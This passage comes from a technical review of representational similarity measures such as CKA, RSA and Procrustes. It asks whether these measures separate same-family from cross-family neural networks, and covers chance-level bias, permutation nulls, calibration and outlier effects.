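For someone planning a same-family control, the AUC is still the more useful number. If a researcher picked one same-family pair and one cross-family pair at random from this collection, the cross-family pair would score higher about 7% of the time with RSA and about 19% with linear predictivity. Those error rates are high for a reference that often consists of a single pair.

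Wu and colleagues also combined the scores using similarity network fusion, which strengthens links between models that are strong under several scores and weakens the rest. The fused result had a d′ of 12.42. But the fused value for two models depends on which other models are in the collection, because the method uses each model's nearest neighbours in that collection. The method can sort a large collection into groups, but its score for a single control pair can't be compared with scores from other collections.

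### Why flexible maps separate families less

Soft matching, Procrustes and linear predictivity all fit a map from one network to the other, and their order in the table follows how much freedom the map has. Soft matching can only pair up units, Procrustes can rotate, and linear predictivity can also stretch and shrink directions. A map with more freedom can undo more of the difference between two families. If two families encode the same distinctions but weight them differently, a free linear map can change the weights back. This happened with the toy networks A and C, where linear predictivity was 1 although the networks' main distinctions were exchanged. The extra freedom raises relatives' scores less because they were already well aligned, so the gap between relatives and strangers narrows.

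The amount of freedom a score allows in matching two networks doesn't fully explain the results in the table. RSA and CKA ignore rotation (RSA only approximately), as Procrustes does, yet they separate the families better than both Procrustes and the stricter soft matching. This may be because the study's Procrustes and soft matching scores average the correlations between matched units, so a unit that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies a lot. CKA gives most weight to the directions of largest variation, and families may differ mainly in those.

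Some of the separation between convolutional networks and vision transformers may also come from how Wu and colleagues extracted the activations, because the vectors they compared play different roles in the two kinds of network. For convolutional networks, they generally used the averaged features that are passed to the classifier. For vision transformers, they averaged the image-patch vectors and left out the class token, a separate vector that standard vision transformers use for classification.

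### Whether families ought to separate

Ranking scores by how well they separate families assumes that the families really differ. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rests on human intuition and that models from different families may sometimes converge. If two families have converged on the same representation, a score should not separate them, and one that does is picking up differences that don't matter. Linear predictivity may have a low d′ because it is too permissive or because the families share the information that a linear map can reach, and the 2026 version does not determine which.

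The circularity is a serious problem for tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If a researcher chooses RSA because it separates families well, and then reports that families are dissimilar by RSA, the choice of score has partly determined the result. Choosing linear predictivity would make a finding of convergence more likely.

The study's results suggest that the six families are not equally distinct. When Wu and colleagues clustered the models by fused similarity, those trained without labels grouped together across architectures, and the ConvNeXt and Swin models grouped with models trained to fill in hidden parts of images. But in a smaller set of vision models, *The Triangle of Similarity* (Sirikova and Chan, 2026) found that architecture was the main predictor of similarity, with transformers forming a tight cluster despite their different training. In that study, CKA and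 Procrustes disagreed markedly on 4 of 21 pairs. So even among vision models, there is no agreed division into families that a good score should recover.

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared the classification decisions of 19 vision models on 20 sets of images. The best behavioural measure separated architectures with a d′ of only 0.61. If convolutional networks and transformers make nearly the same decisions and errors, their representations may not differ in any way that matters.

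Their results also show that d′ depends on both the score and the set of models. Soft matching separated architectures best, but its average d′ was 1.61, less than half its value in the 35-model study.

### Tests where the difference is not in doubt

One way to avoid this circularity is to compare groups of models that certainly differ, such as trained networks and networks with random weights. When Bo and colleagues tested scores on this distinction, Procrustes had an average d′ of 3.73, while canonical correlation had 0.57 and linear predictivity 0.55. They note that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones well. Convergence can't explain linear predictivity's low d′ here, because the untrained networks have learned nothing. The score can therefore miss a large difference, so its poor separation of families is weaker evidence that the families are alike.

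The ReSi benchmark extends this approach to differences that researchers create during training. In three of its six tests, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of five models that differ within the group only in random choices such as the seed. The groups themselves differ in one deliberate way:

- some learn from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones
- some can rely on an artificial clue to the label and others can't
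- some see more heavily altered training examples than others

A good score should give pairs from one group higher values than pairs from different groups.

Another test checks whether nearby layers of a network score higher than distant ones. The remaining two compare models that differ only in their seed, without grouping them, to see whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions.

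The simplest way to score the group tests is to count how often a same-group pair is rated more similar than a cross-group pair, but the ratio of the two kinds of pair can bias this count. Klabunde and colleagues therefore also rank all pairs by similarity and compute the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every same-group pair ranks above every cross-group pair. The value expected by chance is the share of pairs that are same-group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five and 0.17 for five groups of five. The table shows their results for an image classifier (ResNet18 on a 100-class version of ImageNet) and a language model (BERT, fine-tuned to judge film reviews).

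| Score | ResNet18: labels | ResNet18: clues | ResNet18: altered examples | BERT: labels | BERT: clues | BERT: altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| RSA | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Procrustes | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Linear regression | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

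The ranking of scores from the 35-model study does not hold in these tests. On ResNet18, linear regression does better than Procrustes in two of the three tests and better than RSA in one, although it fits the least constrained mapping. On BERT, every score in the table performs poorly on at least one kind of difference. Over all the tests and models, linear CKA ranks first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for networks that process graphs. RSA, the best score in the 35-model study, ranks second for graphs and fifth for language, but only thirteenth of 24 for vision, the domain of that study.

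This ground truth is more reliable than a family label because the researchers caused the differences themselves and checked that the models behaved as intended. But Klabunde and colleagues point out that they can't fully control what a model learns, and that two models with identical behaviour may work differently inside. The group tests keep the architecture fixed, so they don't show how well a score would separate Llama from Gemma.

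Neuroscientists often judge models of the brain by how well they match neural recordings. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether this method would identify the right architecture if it were among the candidates. They replaced the brain with a network of known architecture and compared it with six candidates, one of which had the same architecture but, in all but one case, a different seed.

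For most layers, linear regression gave the highest score to the network with the target's architecture. For some layers of ResNet18, however, the best match was CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that ResNet18 lacks. A neuroscientist relying on that score would have concluded that the target was recurrent. CKA always ranked the correct architecture first, though some others scored nearly as high. These CKA scores used a sample of 3,000 units from each target layer, and the gap widened when all the units were included.

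The twin's lead also varied with the type of image. Han and colleagues measured it with an index of the same form as the contrastive ratio and found it larger for photographs and images of objects than for textures and noise. However, the texture set contained only 135 images, while the others contained about 3,000 each. Plain CKA rises for every pair when there are few inputs, which shrinks the lead, so the number of images may explain part of this result.

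It was harder to identify a network's broad class of architecture than its exact architecture. Han and colleagues compared three target networks with 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers, excluding the target's own architecture. CKA scores did not differ significantly between the two classes for 15 of the 54 target layers, and regression scores did not for 10. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks overlapped considerably. A score that passes a control based on networks differing only in random seed may therefore still be unable to identify more distantly related networks.

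### The gap in language models

No study of language models matches the 35-model study in design, but two from 2026 report how much higher relatives score than strangers.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, examined how 14 small language models represent whether a statement is true. For each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language, Vicidomini found the main direction along which a model's activations differ between true and false versions of a sentence. The cosines between these directions measure how similarly the model represents truth for different kinds of fact. To score two models, Vicidomini correlated their lists of cosines, using only the kinds of fact on which both models are reasonably accurate, and divided the result by the highest correlation that sampling noise would allow. Vicidomini estimated this maximum from how well each model's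 list repeats on fresh samples of sentences.

The corrected scores averaged 0.861 over 15 within-family pairs and 0.786 over 76 cross-family pairs. Vicidomini reported a difference of 0.076 (standard error 0.020), or 3.8 standard errors, and therefore withdrew an earlier claim that the arrangement is identical across families.

Within-family and cross-family scores can overlap substantially even when their means differ by 3.8 standard errors, because the standard error shrinks as the number of pairs grows. If the standard error comes from the usual formula and both groups have the same spread, the scores of single pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.07. The d′ would then be about 1.1, and a random within-family pair would outscore a random cross-family pair a little under 80% of the time.

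In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 18 reasoning concepts in six forms, including English, Chinese, Python and mathematical notation, and ran them through five language models. For each model, they averaged each concept's representations over the six forms and found the ten directions that best capture how the concepts differ. They then used canonical correlation to compare the models within these directions. The only same-family pair, Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, scored 0.92, and the nine cross-family pairs scored between 0.79 and 0.90. RSA on the 18 averaged concepts gave 0.93 for the Qwen pair and 0.77 to 0.89 for the others.

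The highest cross-family score, 0.90, is for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Yuan and Su list this pair as cross-family in their results but count Llama and Mistral as one family when describing their choice of models. Counting the pair as same-family would leave 0.88 as the highest cross-family score.

Both gaps are much smaller than the one in the forum experiment, where the Llama pair's highest CKA was four to five times that of the cross-family pairs. The studies that found the smaller gaps first reduce the activations to something models are expected to share, such as the arrangement of facts or concepts, which discards much of what distinguishes families.

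### Pairs that share a model

Vicidomini's 91 pairs come from only 14 models, so they are not independent. If one model is unusual, all 13 of its scores shift together, but the usual standard error formula treats those shifts as independent.

The usual formula can greatly understate the standard error of an average over pairs. Suppose each score is the sum of an overall level, a contribution from each of the two models, and noise specific to the pair, where each contribution and the noise have the same variance. With 14 models, the true standard error of the average over all pairs is then three times what the formula gives. In a difference between within-family and cross-family averages, the model contributions partly cancel because most models appear in both averages, but they don't cancel completely when families differ in size.

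Vicidomini's families differ in size. Five of the 14 models are Qwen2.5, and they supply 10 of the 15 within-family pairs. Three of these five, all with 3 billion parameters, have the highest average agreement with the other models in the study, so they raise the within-family average partly because they agree well with models in general. Fitting the published averages with a general level of agreement for each model and a family effect lowers the gap between within-family and cross-family pairs from 0.076 to about 0.056. Some of the remaining gap comes from inherited weights, which at least three of the 15 pairs share. Two of these pairs consist of a base model and its instruct version, and the third is the pruned Llama 3.2 pair.

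Yuan and Su's results show the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-2 XL, the oldest and smallest of their models, appears in four of the nine cross-family pairs, and those four have the lowest scores. Excluding GPT-2 XL reduces the Qwen pair's lead over the cross-family average from 0.08 to about 0.05.

Resampling models instead of pairs gives a better standard error. The researcher draws 14 models at random with replacement from the original 14, keeps all the scores among them except those between a model and its own copy, and recomputes the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the gaps estimates the standard error. If the claim is about families in general, the researcher should resample whole families rather than individual models. Vicidomini's data could give only a rough family-level estimate, because just four of the six families have more than one member.

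Shuffling the family labels tests only whether the gap is larger than an arbitrary grouping of the same models would produce. The researcher keeps the table of scores fixed, repeatedly reassigns the labels among the models at random, and recomputes the gap each time. The p-value is the share of groupings, including the real one, whose gap is at least as large as the real gap. Every model keeps all its scores, so shuffling preserves the dependence between pairs. Yuan and Su apply the same reasoning to their input texts. Each text contributes to many distances, so they move whole rows and columns of the distance table together.

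Shuffling also shows when a study has too few models. Yuan and Su's five models form ten pairs, and only the Qwen pair is from the same family. That pair has the highest score, so the p-value is 0.1, the lowest this design allows. Six models in three families of two can be grouped in 15 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.067. Eight models in four families of two can be grouped in 105 ways, which allows a p-value just below 0.01.

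## Reading a cross-family score between chance and a same-family reference

To interpret a cross-family score, a researcher needs two other scores for comparison. The lower is the score that unrelated representations would get, and the upper is the same-family reference. For plain CKA, the lower score can be almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so the researcher can't assume it is zero.

### How plain CKA gives unrelated networks a high score

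Suppose two networks of width d output only independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, and a researcher compares them on n inputs. In each network's table of dot products, the entry where an input meets itself is about d. The dot product of two different inputs averages zero, but its square averages d. The squared entries of one table therefore add up to about

n·d² + n²·d = n·d·(n + d)

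When the researcher multiplies the two tables entry by entry, the diagonal contributes n·d², and the other products cancel on average. Ignoring the small effect of centring, this gives the formula used earlier for unrelated networks:

CKA ≈ n·d² / (n·d·(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

For 200 inputs and a width of 8,192, the formula gives 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, simulated this case and also got 0.976. The value would still be 0.45 with 10,000 inputs, and reaching 0.05 would take about 156,000.

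Gröger and colleagues describe the same bias in terms of units. Any unit in one network has a small covariance by chance with any unit in the other, and the square of this covariance averages 1/(n − 1). Two networks with d₁ and d₂ units have d₁·d₂ such covariances, so their squares add up to about d₁·d₂/(n − 1). This sum can be large even though each covariance is small, because wide networks have millions of them.

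Real representations have a lower chance level because their variation is concentrated in fewer directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, express this through the effective dimension. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances along a representation's principal components, its effective dimension is

D = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

Fifty equally strong directions give D = 50, and a single dominant direction gives a value near 1. If a researcher shuffles the inputs of one network at random, the plain CKA of networks A and B averages exactly

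b = √(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1)

The toy networks A and C from the first section both have D = 400/272, or 1.47, so their chance level on four inputs is 0.49. Their CKA of 0.47 was slightly below chance, so their debiased score was −0.04.

When two networks have the same effective dimension, the plain and debiased scores are related approximately by

plain CKA ≈ b + (1 − b) × debiased CKA

Comparing plain and debiased CKA scores gives an estimate of the chance level in a real comparison. Tang and colleagues scored 14 language models on 200 questions with both versions. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.718 with plain CKA and 0.646 with debiased CKA, which implies a chance level of about 0.20. Related pairs averaged 0.843 and 0.801, which implies 0.21. The formula for independent random numbers gives 0.95 at a width of 4,096, which is far too high for these models. A chance level of 0.2 on 200 inputs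 corresponds to an effective dimension of about 40.

The bias also narrows the gap between same-family and cross-family scores. With a chance level of 0.2, a debiased cross-family score of 0.2 becomes a plain score of 0.36, while a debiased same-family score of 0.9 becomes 0.92. The same-family score is then only 2.6 times the cross-family score, when it should be 4.5 times.

Chance levels can differ between pairs even within one study. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, a study of models trained on one language each, reports plain CKA for matched and shuffled translations. At the middle layer, the English and Uzbek models scored 0.80 on matched translations and 0.25 on shuffled ones, while the English and Amharic models scored 0.81 and 0.41. Subtracting the chance level (the shuffled score) from the matched score and dividing by one minus the chance level gives 0.73 for Uzbek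 and 0.68 for Amharic, which reverses their order.

### Debiasing and shuffling

In the simulation by Tang and colleagues, debiasing lowered the score of unrelated random vectors from 0.976 to 0.001. Shi and colleagues show that under random shuffling the debiased score averages zero and has a standard deviation of

√(2 / (n(n − 3)))

This is 0.007 for 200 inputs and 0.00014 for 10,000. More inputs therefore make the debiased score more precise without shifting its zero.

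The correction is specific to CKA. A permutation null works for any score because the researcher estimates the chance level by breaking the correspondence between inputs:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the order of one network's inputs and compute the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle K times.
4. Add one to the number of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one, and divide by K + 1 to get the p-value.

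Shuffling preserves each network's width, effective dimension and arrangement of inputs, and removes only the agreement between the two networks. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. This takes little compute for CKA, because shuffling only reorders the rows and columns of an existing table. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

For neighbour overlap, the chance level depends only on the number of neighbours k and the number of inputs n. Two random lists of k neighbours, drawn from n − 1 candidates, share a fraction k/(n − 1) on average. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01. The highest overlap that Huh and colleagues found between a vision model and a language model, 0.16, was about 16 times the chance level. It was still far below 1, so we can't tell from the chance level alone whether 0.16 is a strong alignment.

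A very small p-value doesn't show how alike two networks are either, because it also depends on the number of inputs. On 10,000 inputs, a debiased CKA of 0.2 at a single pair of layers lies about 1,400 standard deviations above zero. Doubling the number of inputs would raise that to about 2,800 without making the networks any more alike.

Shuffling is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable when the networks are unrelated. If a probe set contains several passages from each document, for example, the passages are not independent. In such cases, Gröger and colleagues advise using only shuffles that preserve the grouping.

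A restricted shuffle can also set a stricter chance level. *Dogs aren’t Cars*, a study of vision models, argues that when a probe set spans many categories, CKA mainly reflects agreement about the categories and not about individual images. Shuffling images only within their category would preserve category agreement in the null, so a score above the null would have to come from agreement about individual images.

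### Width, depth and the calibrated score

Gröger and colleagues asked how much of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes from chance levels that rise with model size. They found that larger models tend to be wider, which raises the chance level of scores such as CKA, and deeper, which gives more layer pairs from which to pick the highest score.

The highest score tends to rise with the number of layers, even when every layer pair has the same chance level. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of four would on average be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 1,280 about 3.2 standard deviations above it. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the highest plain CKA still rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128.

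To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and take the 95th percentile as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. If the reported number is a maximum over layers, the shuffled scores must be maxima too. The researcher applies one shuffle to all the layers of a network, recomputes the score for every layer pair and records the highest. In the simulations, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum does not remove the inflation.

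They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 1,024 captioned images, with 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each score, they measured how strongly the similarity between language and vision models correlates with the language model's capability. The table gives this correlation before and after calibration. The Procrustes values come from a smaller set with four vision models.

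| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend in the global scores shrinks or disappears, while the trend in neighbour overlap hardly changes. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs also shows no alignment, so the models' representations seem to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Video models give a similar result.

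The finding is about the trend, not about whether the models are similar. All 204 model pairs were significantly above chance on both kinds of score. The correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is also well above zero.

### The dispute over the layer maximum

Shi and colleagues replied that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. The threshold for the maximum tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance level, which is the pair with the highest effective dimension. If the highest real score comes from a different pair, calibration can subtract one pair's chance level from another pair's score.

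Take two invented language models, each compared with the same vision model:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score at any layer pair | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chance level at that layer pair | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest chance level at any layer pair | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Score corrected by its own chance level | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Score corrected by the highest chance level | 0.29 | 0.17 |

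The larger model aligns better than the smaller one at the best layer pair, even after correcting that pair's score for chance. But another of the larger model's layers has a high effective dimension, and correcting the maximum score by that layer's chance level makes the larger model look less aligned.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. For each family, they computed the rank correlation between model size and the maximum CKA with a vision model, then averaged it over vision models.

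| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the raw score rose by 0.024 per doubling of model size and the threshold rose by 0.006. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at either the middle or the end of the networks, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

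Their evidence has weaknesses. It includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a significant trend. For LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, to −0.88, although Shi and colleagues had predicted it would not. The mismatch between layers therefore can't fully explain that reversal.

The fixed-layer result also depends on preprocessing. It holds when extreme activations are cut off, as in the study by Huh and colleagues. When vectors were only scaled to unit length, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Neighbour overlap is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than the calibrated results alone suggest.

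The two studies also disagree about debiased CKA. Its chance level is zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly affect it. Shi and colleagues found that calibration moved its trends by 0.06 or less, but Gröger and colleagues report a drop from 0.65 to −0.01. Such a large drop is hard to attribute to chance similarity, because the standard deviation of a shuffled score on 1,024 inputs is only 0.0014. One study measures the trend across pooled families and the other within each family, but this doesn't explain why calibration changed the result so much in one of them.

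Debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance is the safest choice for a same-family control. If the researcher reports the maximum score across layer pairs, it helps to show the chance level for the highest-scoring pair next to the threshold for the maximum.

### Adding the upper mark

The calibrated score measures the distance from chance to perfect similarity. But perfect similarity is an unrealistic standard for separately trained networks. In the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, even two Pythia models that differed only in their seed scored 0.76. Replacing the perfect score with the same-family reference gives

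position = (score − null) / (same-family reference − null)

A position of 0 means the cross-family pair scores at chance, and a position of 1 means it scores as high as the same-family reference. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible.

The formula assumes that both pairs have the same chance level. Gröger and colleagues found that this assumption can fail even within a family. They compared vision transformers of different widths from the same family on 1,024 images, and the threshold for plain CKA rose with the combined width of the pair (correlation 0.88). When chance levels differ, a researcher should correct each score by its own null before dividing.

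Suppose the cross-family pair scores 0.5 with a chance level of 0.3, and the same-family pair scores 0.8 with a chance level of 0.1. The corrected scores are 0.29 and 0.78, so the position is 0.29/0.78 = 0.37. Using the average chance level of 0.2 for both pairs would give 0.50.

The forum experiment *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia)* compared a pair of Llama models with four cross-family pairs. It used debiased CKA on 10,000 prompts, so its chance score is practically zero. The position of a cross-family score between chance and the same-family reference is therefore that score divided by the Llama pair's score, which is 0.605 for the means and 0.914 for the maxima.

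| Cross-family pair | Position by mean | Position by maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Pythia-1.4B | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Pythia-2.8B | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The choice of summary matters most for the smaller Llama and Pythia models. Their position is 0.23 using the maximum, almost the highest in the table, but only 0.09 using the mean.

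Tang and colleagues got a very different result. They treated base and instruct versions of the same model as related and all other pairs as unrelated. With debiased CKA, the unrelated pairs averaged 0.646 and the related pairs 0.801, which puts the unrelated pairs 0.81 of the way from chance to the same-family reference (0.646/0.801). Plain CKA would have given 0.85 if chance were assumed to be zero, but subtracting the estimated chance level of 0.2 from both scores brings this back to 0.81.

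### Why one study gives 0.2 and the other 0.8

Both studies used debiased CKA on language models, but one places unrelated models near the bottom of the range and the other near the top. Tang and colleagues' score for unrelated models is 0.71 times the Llama pair's maximum, whereas the highest score from Gemma and Qwen is 0.28 times the base-instruct average. Most of this gap comes from the cross-family scores themselves. The difference in reference pairs explains little of it, though the two Llama models differ in size and a base model and its instruct version do not.

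The number of inputs can't explain the difference of 0.4 either. Using 200 inputs instead of 10,000 makes a debiased score noisier, but the standard deviation is only 0.007.

The choice of layers explains only part of the difference. Tang and colleagues compared models at layer 18, whereas the forum means cover all 81 combinations of nine depths, including early layers paired with late ones. This lowers the means but not the maxima, which still reached only 0.22.

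The texts and token positions are more likely causes. Tang and colleagues used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and took the activations at the last token. Short questions tend to end with a question mark, so the tokenizers are unlikely to differ on where the text ends. The forum experiment used passages from the Pile, which can be long and end anywhere. The author doesn't specify in the write-up how they reduced each prompt's activations to one vector. If they took the last token, the tokenizer mismatch described earlier may have lowered the scores.

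The Pile mixes computer code, scientific papers, web pages and other kinds of text. If CKA mainly reflects agreement about broad categories, as *Dogs aren’t Cars* argues for images, this variety should produce higher scores than a set of similar questions. The Pile gave lower scores, so some other difference must outweigh the effect of variety.

The models in the forum experiment are also smaller, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, while most of the others have 7 to 14 billion. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that larger models have more similar representations. Running the six small models on the 200 questions and comparing their representations at the last token would separate the effect of the models from that of the procedure. If their cross-family scores rose to about 0.6, the models could not be the main cause of the lower scores in the forum experiment.

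### Why a position is not a percentage

CKA does not rise in proportion to what two networks have in common, as the earlier mixture example showed, so a position of 0.24 does not mean that two networks share 24% of the structure that same-family networks share. Gröger and colleagues analyse another idealised case, in which a fraction ρ of each unit's variance comes from a signal common to both networks and the rest is independent noise. With enough inputs, the CKA is ρ².

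In this model, the scores of 0.222 for Gemma and Qwen and 0.914 for the Llama pair correspond to shared variances of 47% and 96%. Gemma and Qwen would share about half as much variance as the Llama pair, although their position is only 0.24. For Tang and colleagues, the same calculation converts a position of 0.81 into a shared-variance ratio of 0.90. Real representations don't follow this model exactly, and a different model of sharing would give different percentages.

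Changing the scale of a score can change its position between chance and the same-family reference without changing the order of any pairs. For example, squaring every score turns a position of 0.5 into 0.25 when the null is zero. Positions computed with CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap are therefore not necessarily on a common scale, even though they all run from chance to a same-family reference.

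An error in the reference also makes the position wrong. If a cross-family pair scores 0.2 and the null is zero, the position is 0.22 with a reference of 0.9 and 0.40 with a reference of 0.5. A researcher with several same-family pairs can report the position against both the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring pair.

### Untrained networks as another zero

Two networks can score above the permutation null even if they learned nothing in common. To account for this, a researcher can set zero at the score the same architectures get with random weights on correctly paired inputs.

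Tang and colleagues measured debiased CKA for seven base models and for the same models with random weights. The average was 0.69 for the trained models and 0.46 for the random ones. A likely explanation for the 0.46 is that texts with many words in common get similar vectors even in untrained networks. Finite-sample bias can't explain it, because the debiased score removes that bias.

Setting the zero at 0.46 lowers the position of unrelated models from 0.81 to 0.55, or to 0.67 if we use the 0.69 average for base models as their score. These values are rough because Tang and colleagues didn't report an untrained score for the related pairs. Each pair needs a zero measured on its own untrained versions, since a base model and its instruct version share an architecture and a tokenizer and might score well above 0.46 even without training.

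Subtracting the untrained score also assumes that training adds to the similarity already there, but training may replace it instead. In the earlier comparison of Qwen2 with FLAN-T5, the untrained networks scored about 0.8 and the trained ones about 0.01. With those scores, the numerator of the position would be negative even if the trained networks share some structure that the untrained ones lack. Reporting the trained and untrained scores side by side is safer than treating their difference as the learned part.

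### From a position to an amount

The permutation null tests whether two networks share any structure. The same-family reference tests whether the procedure could have given a higher score if they had shared more. Neither shows how much they share, because we can't infer from the chance and same-family scores alone how the score changes with the amount of shared structure.

A series of reference pairs, ordered by how closely the models are related, would help. It could start with a base model and its instruct version, then move to two seeds of one recipe, two architectures trained on the same text, and finally two models with no known connection. Finding that a cross-family pair scores about the same as two architectures trained on the same text would be more informative than a position of 0.4. The series would also show whether the score distinguishes the intermediate pairs or stays flat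 until the models are closely related.

Training such a series takes a lot of compute, but a researcher can make a simpler one from the same-family pair by mispairing some of its inputs. If a fraction q of the inputs stay correctly paired and the rest are shuffled, about q² of the entries in the two tables still correspond, because an entry corresponds only when both of its inputs are correctly paired. The debiased CKA therefore falls to about q² times its original value.

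For the Llama pair, shuffling half of the prompts would lower the maximum from 0.914 to about 0.23, close to the 0.222 for Gemma and Qwen. Like the diluted samples in the virus test, this shows how the score responds to a known loss, and it takes almost no extra computation. But language models from different families don't agree perfectly on half of their inputs and not at all on the rest, so the dilution series can't replace real pairs of intermediate closeness.

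## When relatives score low and unrelated models score high

A same-family reference works only if relatives score high and less similar models score lower. Published comparisons include exceptions to both. In one study, two sizes of the same model have the lowest score of any pair, and in another, two models from different developers have the highest.

### Gemma and Pythia models that score low with their relatives

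In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, a study of how language models play games together, Potter and colleagues compared 23 models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. This gave 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself. They ran 1,000 passages from Wikipedia (the WikiText dataset) through each model. Their main similarity score is linear CKA at the last token, averaged over all pairs of layers.

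The 4B and 12B instruct versions of Google's Gemma 3 have the lowest score, 0.106. A researcher who used them as the same-family reference would find that every cross-family pair scored higher. Averaging over layers lowers all scores, so even Microsoft's phi-4 gets only 0.92 with itself, the highest value in the study. But the averaging does not explain the Gemma result, because the pair still came last, at 0.288, when Potter and colleagues averaged each layer's best match instead. Gemma models also scored low with most other models, although same-family pairs tended to score high.

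In Jeong's study of 21 emotions, the base version of Gemma-3 1B, the smallest Gemma 3 model, had an RSA score of about 0.20 with every other model, regardless of family. Jeong links the low scores to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in the same direction. The model's anisotropy was 0.997, meaning that nearly all its vectors pointed the same way. Instruction tuning lowered it only to 0.982, and Jeong considers comparisons unreliable above 0.95.

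Jeong points out that rescaling each model's list of distances to a common mean and spread can't change the score, because a correlation ignores such rescaling. Jeong instead recommends reporting the anisotropy next to each score, so that readers treat a model with extreme anisotropy as unreliably measured rather than genuinely different.

An older example comes from the Pythia family. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the models' representations of individual tokens using an unbiased version of CKA, averaged over many 1,024-token stretches. The middle layers of the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models were alike, but those of the 2.8B model scored low with all three. This difference doesn't show up in the models' performance, which improves steadily with size.

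Brown and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is the size of the attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, which have 80 dimensions in the 2.8B model and 128 or 256 in the other three. They did not test this. The Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters have even smaller heads, with 64 dimensions, so comparing those with the larger models would be an easy first check. The forum experiment also used a Pythia-2.8B, but its pair with Pythia-1.4B had a similarly low mean, so this oddity probably doesn't explain the low Pythia scores there.

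### How one direction can dominate CKA

Because CKA gives most weight to the directions of largest variation, a single unit with huge values can determine almost the whole score.

A single outlier activation can distort CKA in either direction. Suppose we add a third unit to network A from the toy example, with an activation of 40 for "cat" and 0 for the other inputs. The enlarged network still represents everything that A does, but its CKA with A is 0.42 instead of 1. If we add the same unit to the network that only distinguishes cat and truck from dog and car, which scored 0 against A, the two enlarged networks have a CKA of 1.00 to two decimals.

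The general case is simple when one direction accounts for nearly all the variance. If both networks have such a direction, then

CKA ≈ r²

where r is the correlation between the inputs' positions along the two directions. If only one network has a dominant direction and the other spreads its variance evenly over D directions, then

CKA ≤ 1/√D

For D = 40, close to the effective dimension estimated earlier for language models, the limit is 0.16. A single direction in one of two related models could bring their score below 0.16, no matter how much else they share.

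Debiased CKA solves only part of the problem. In the toy example, only one input has the outlier, so it adds only to the diagonal of the table, which debiased CKA ignores. If two inputs have the outlier, the off-diagonal entry for that pair is also huge, and debiased CKA still includes it.

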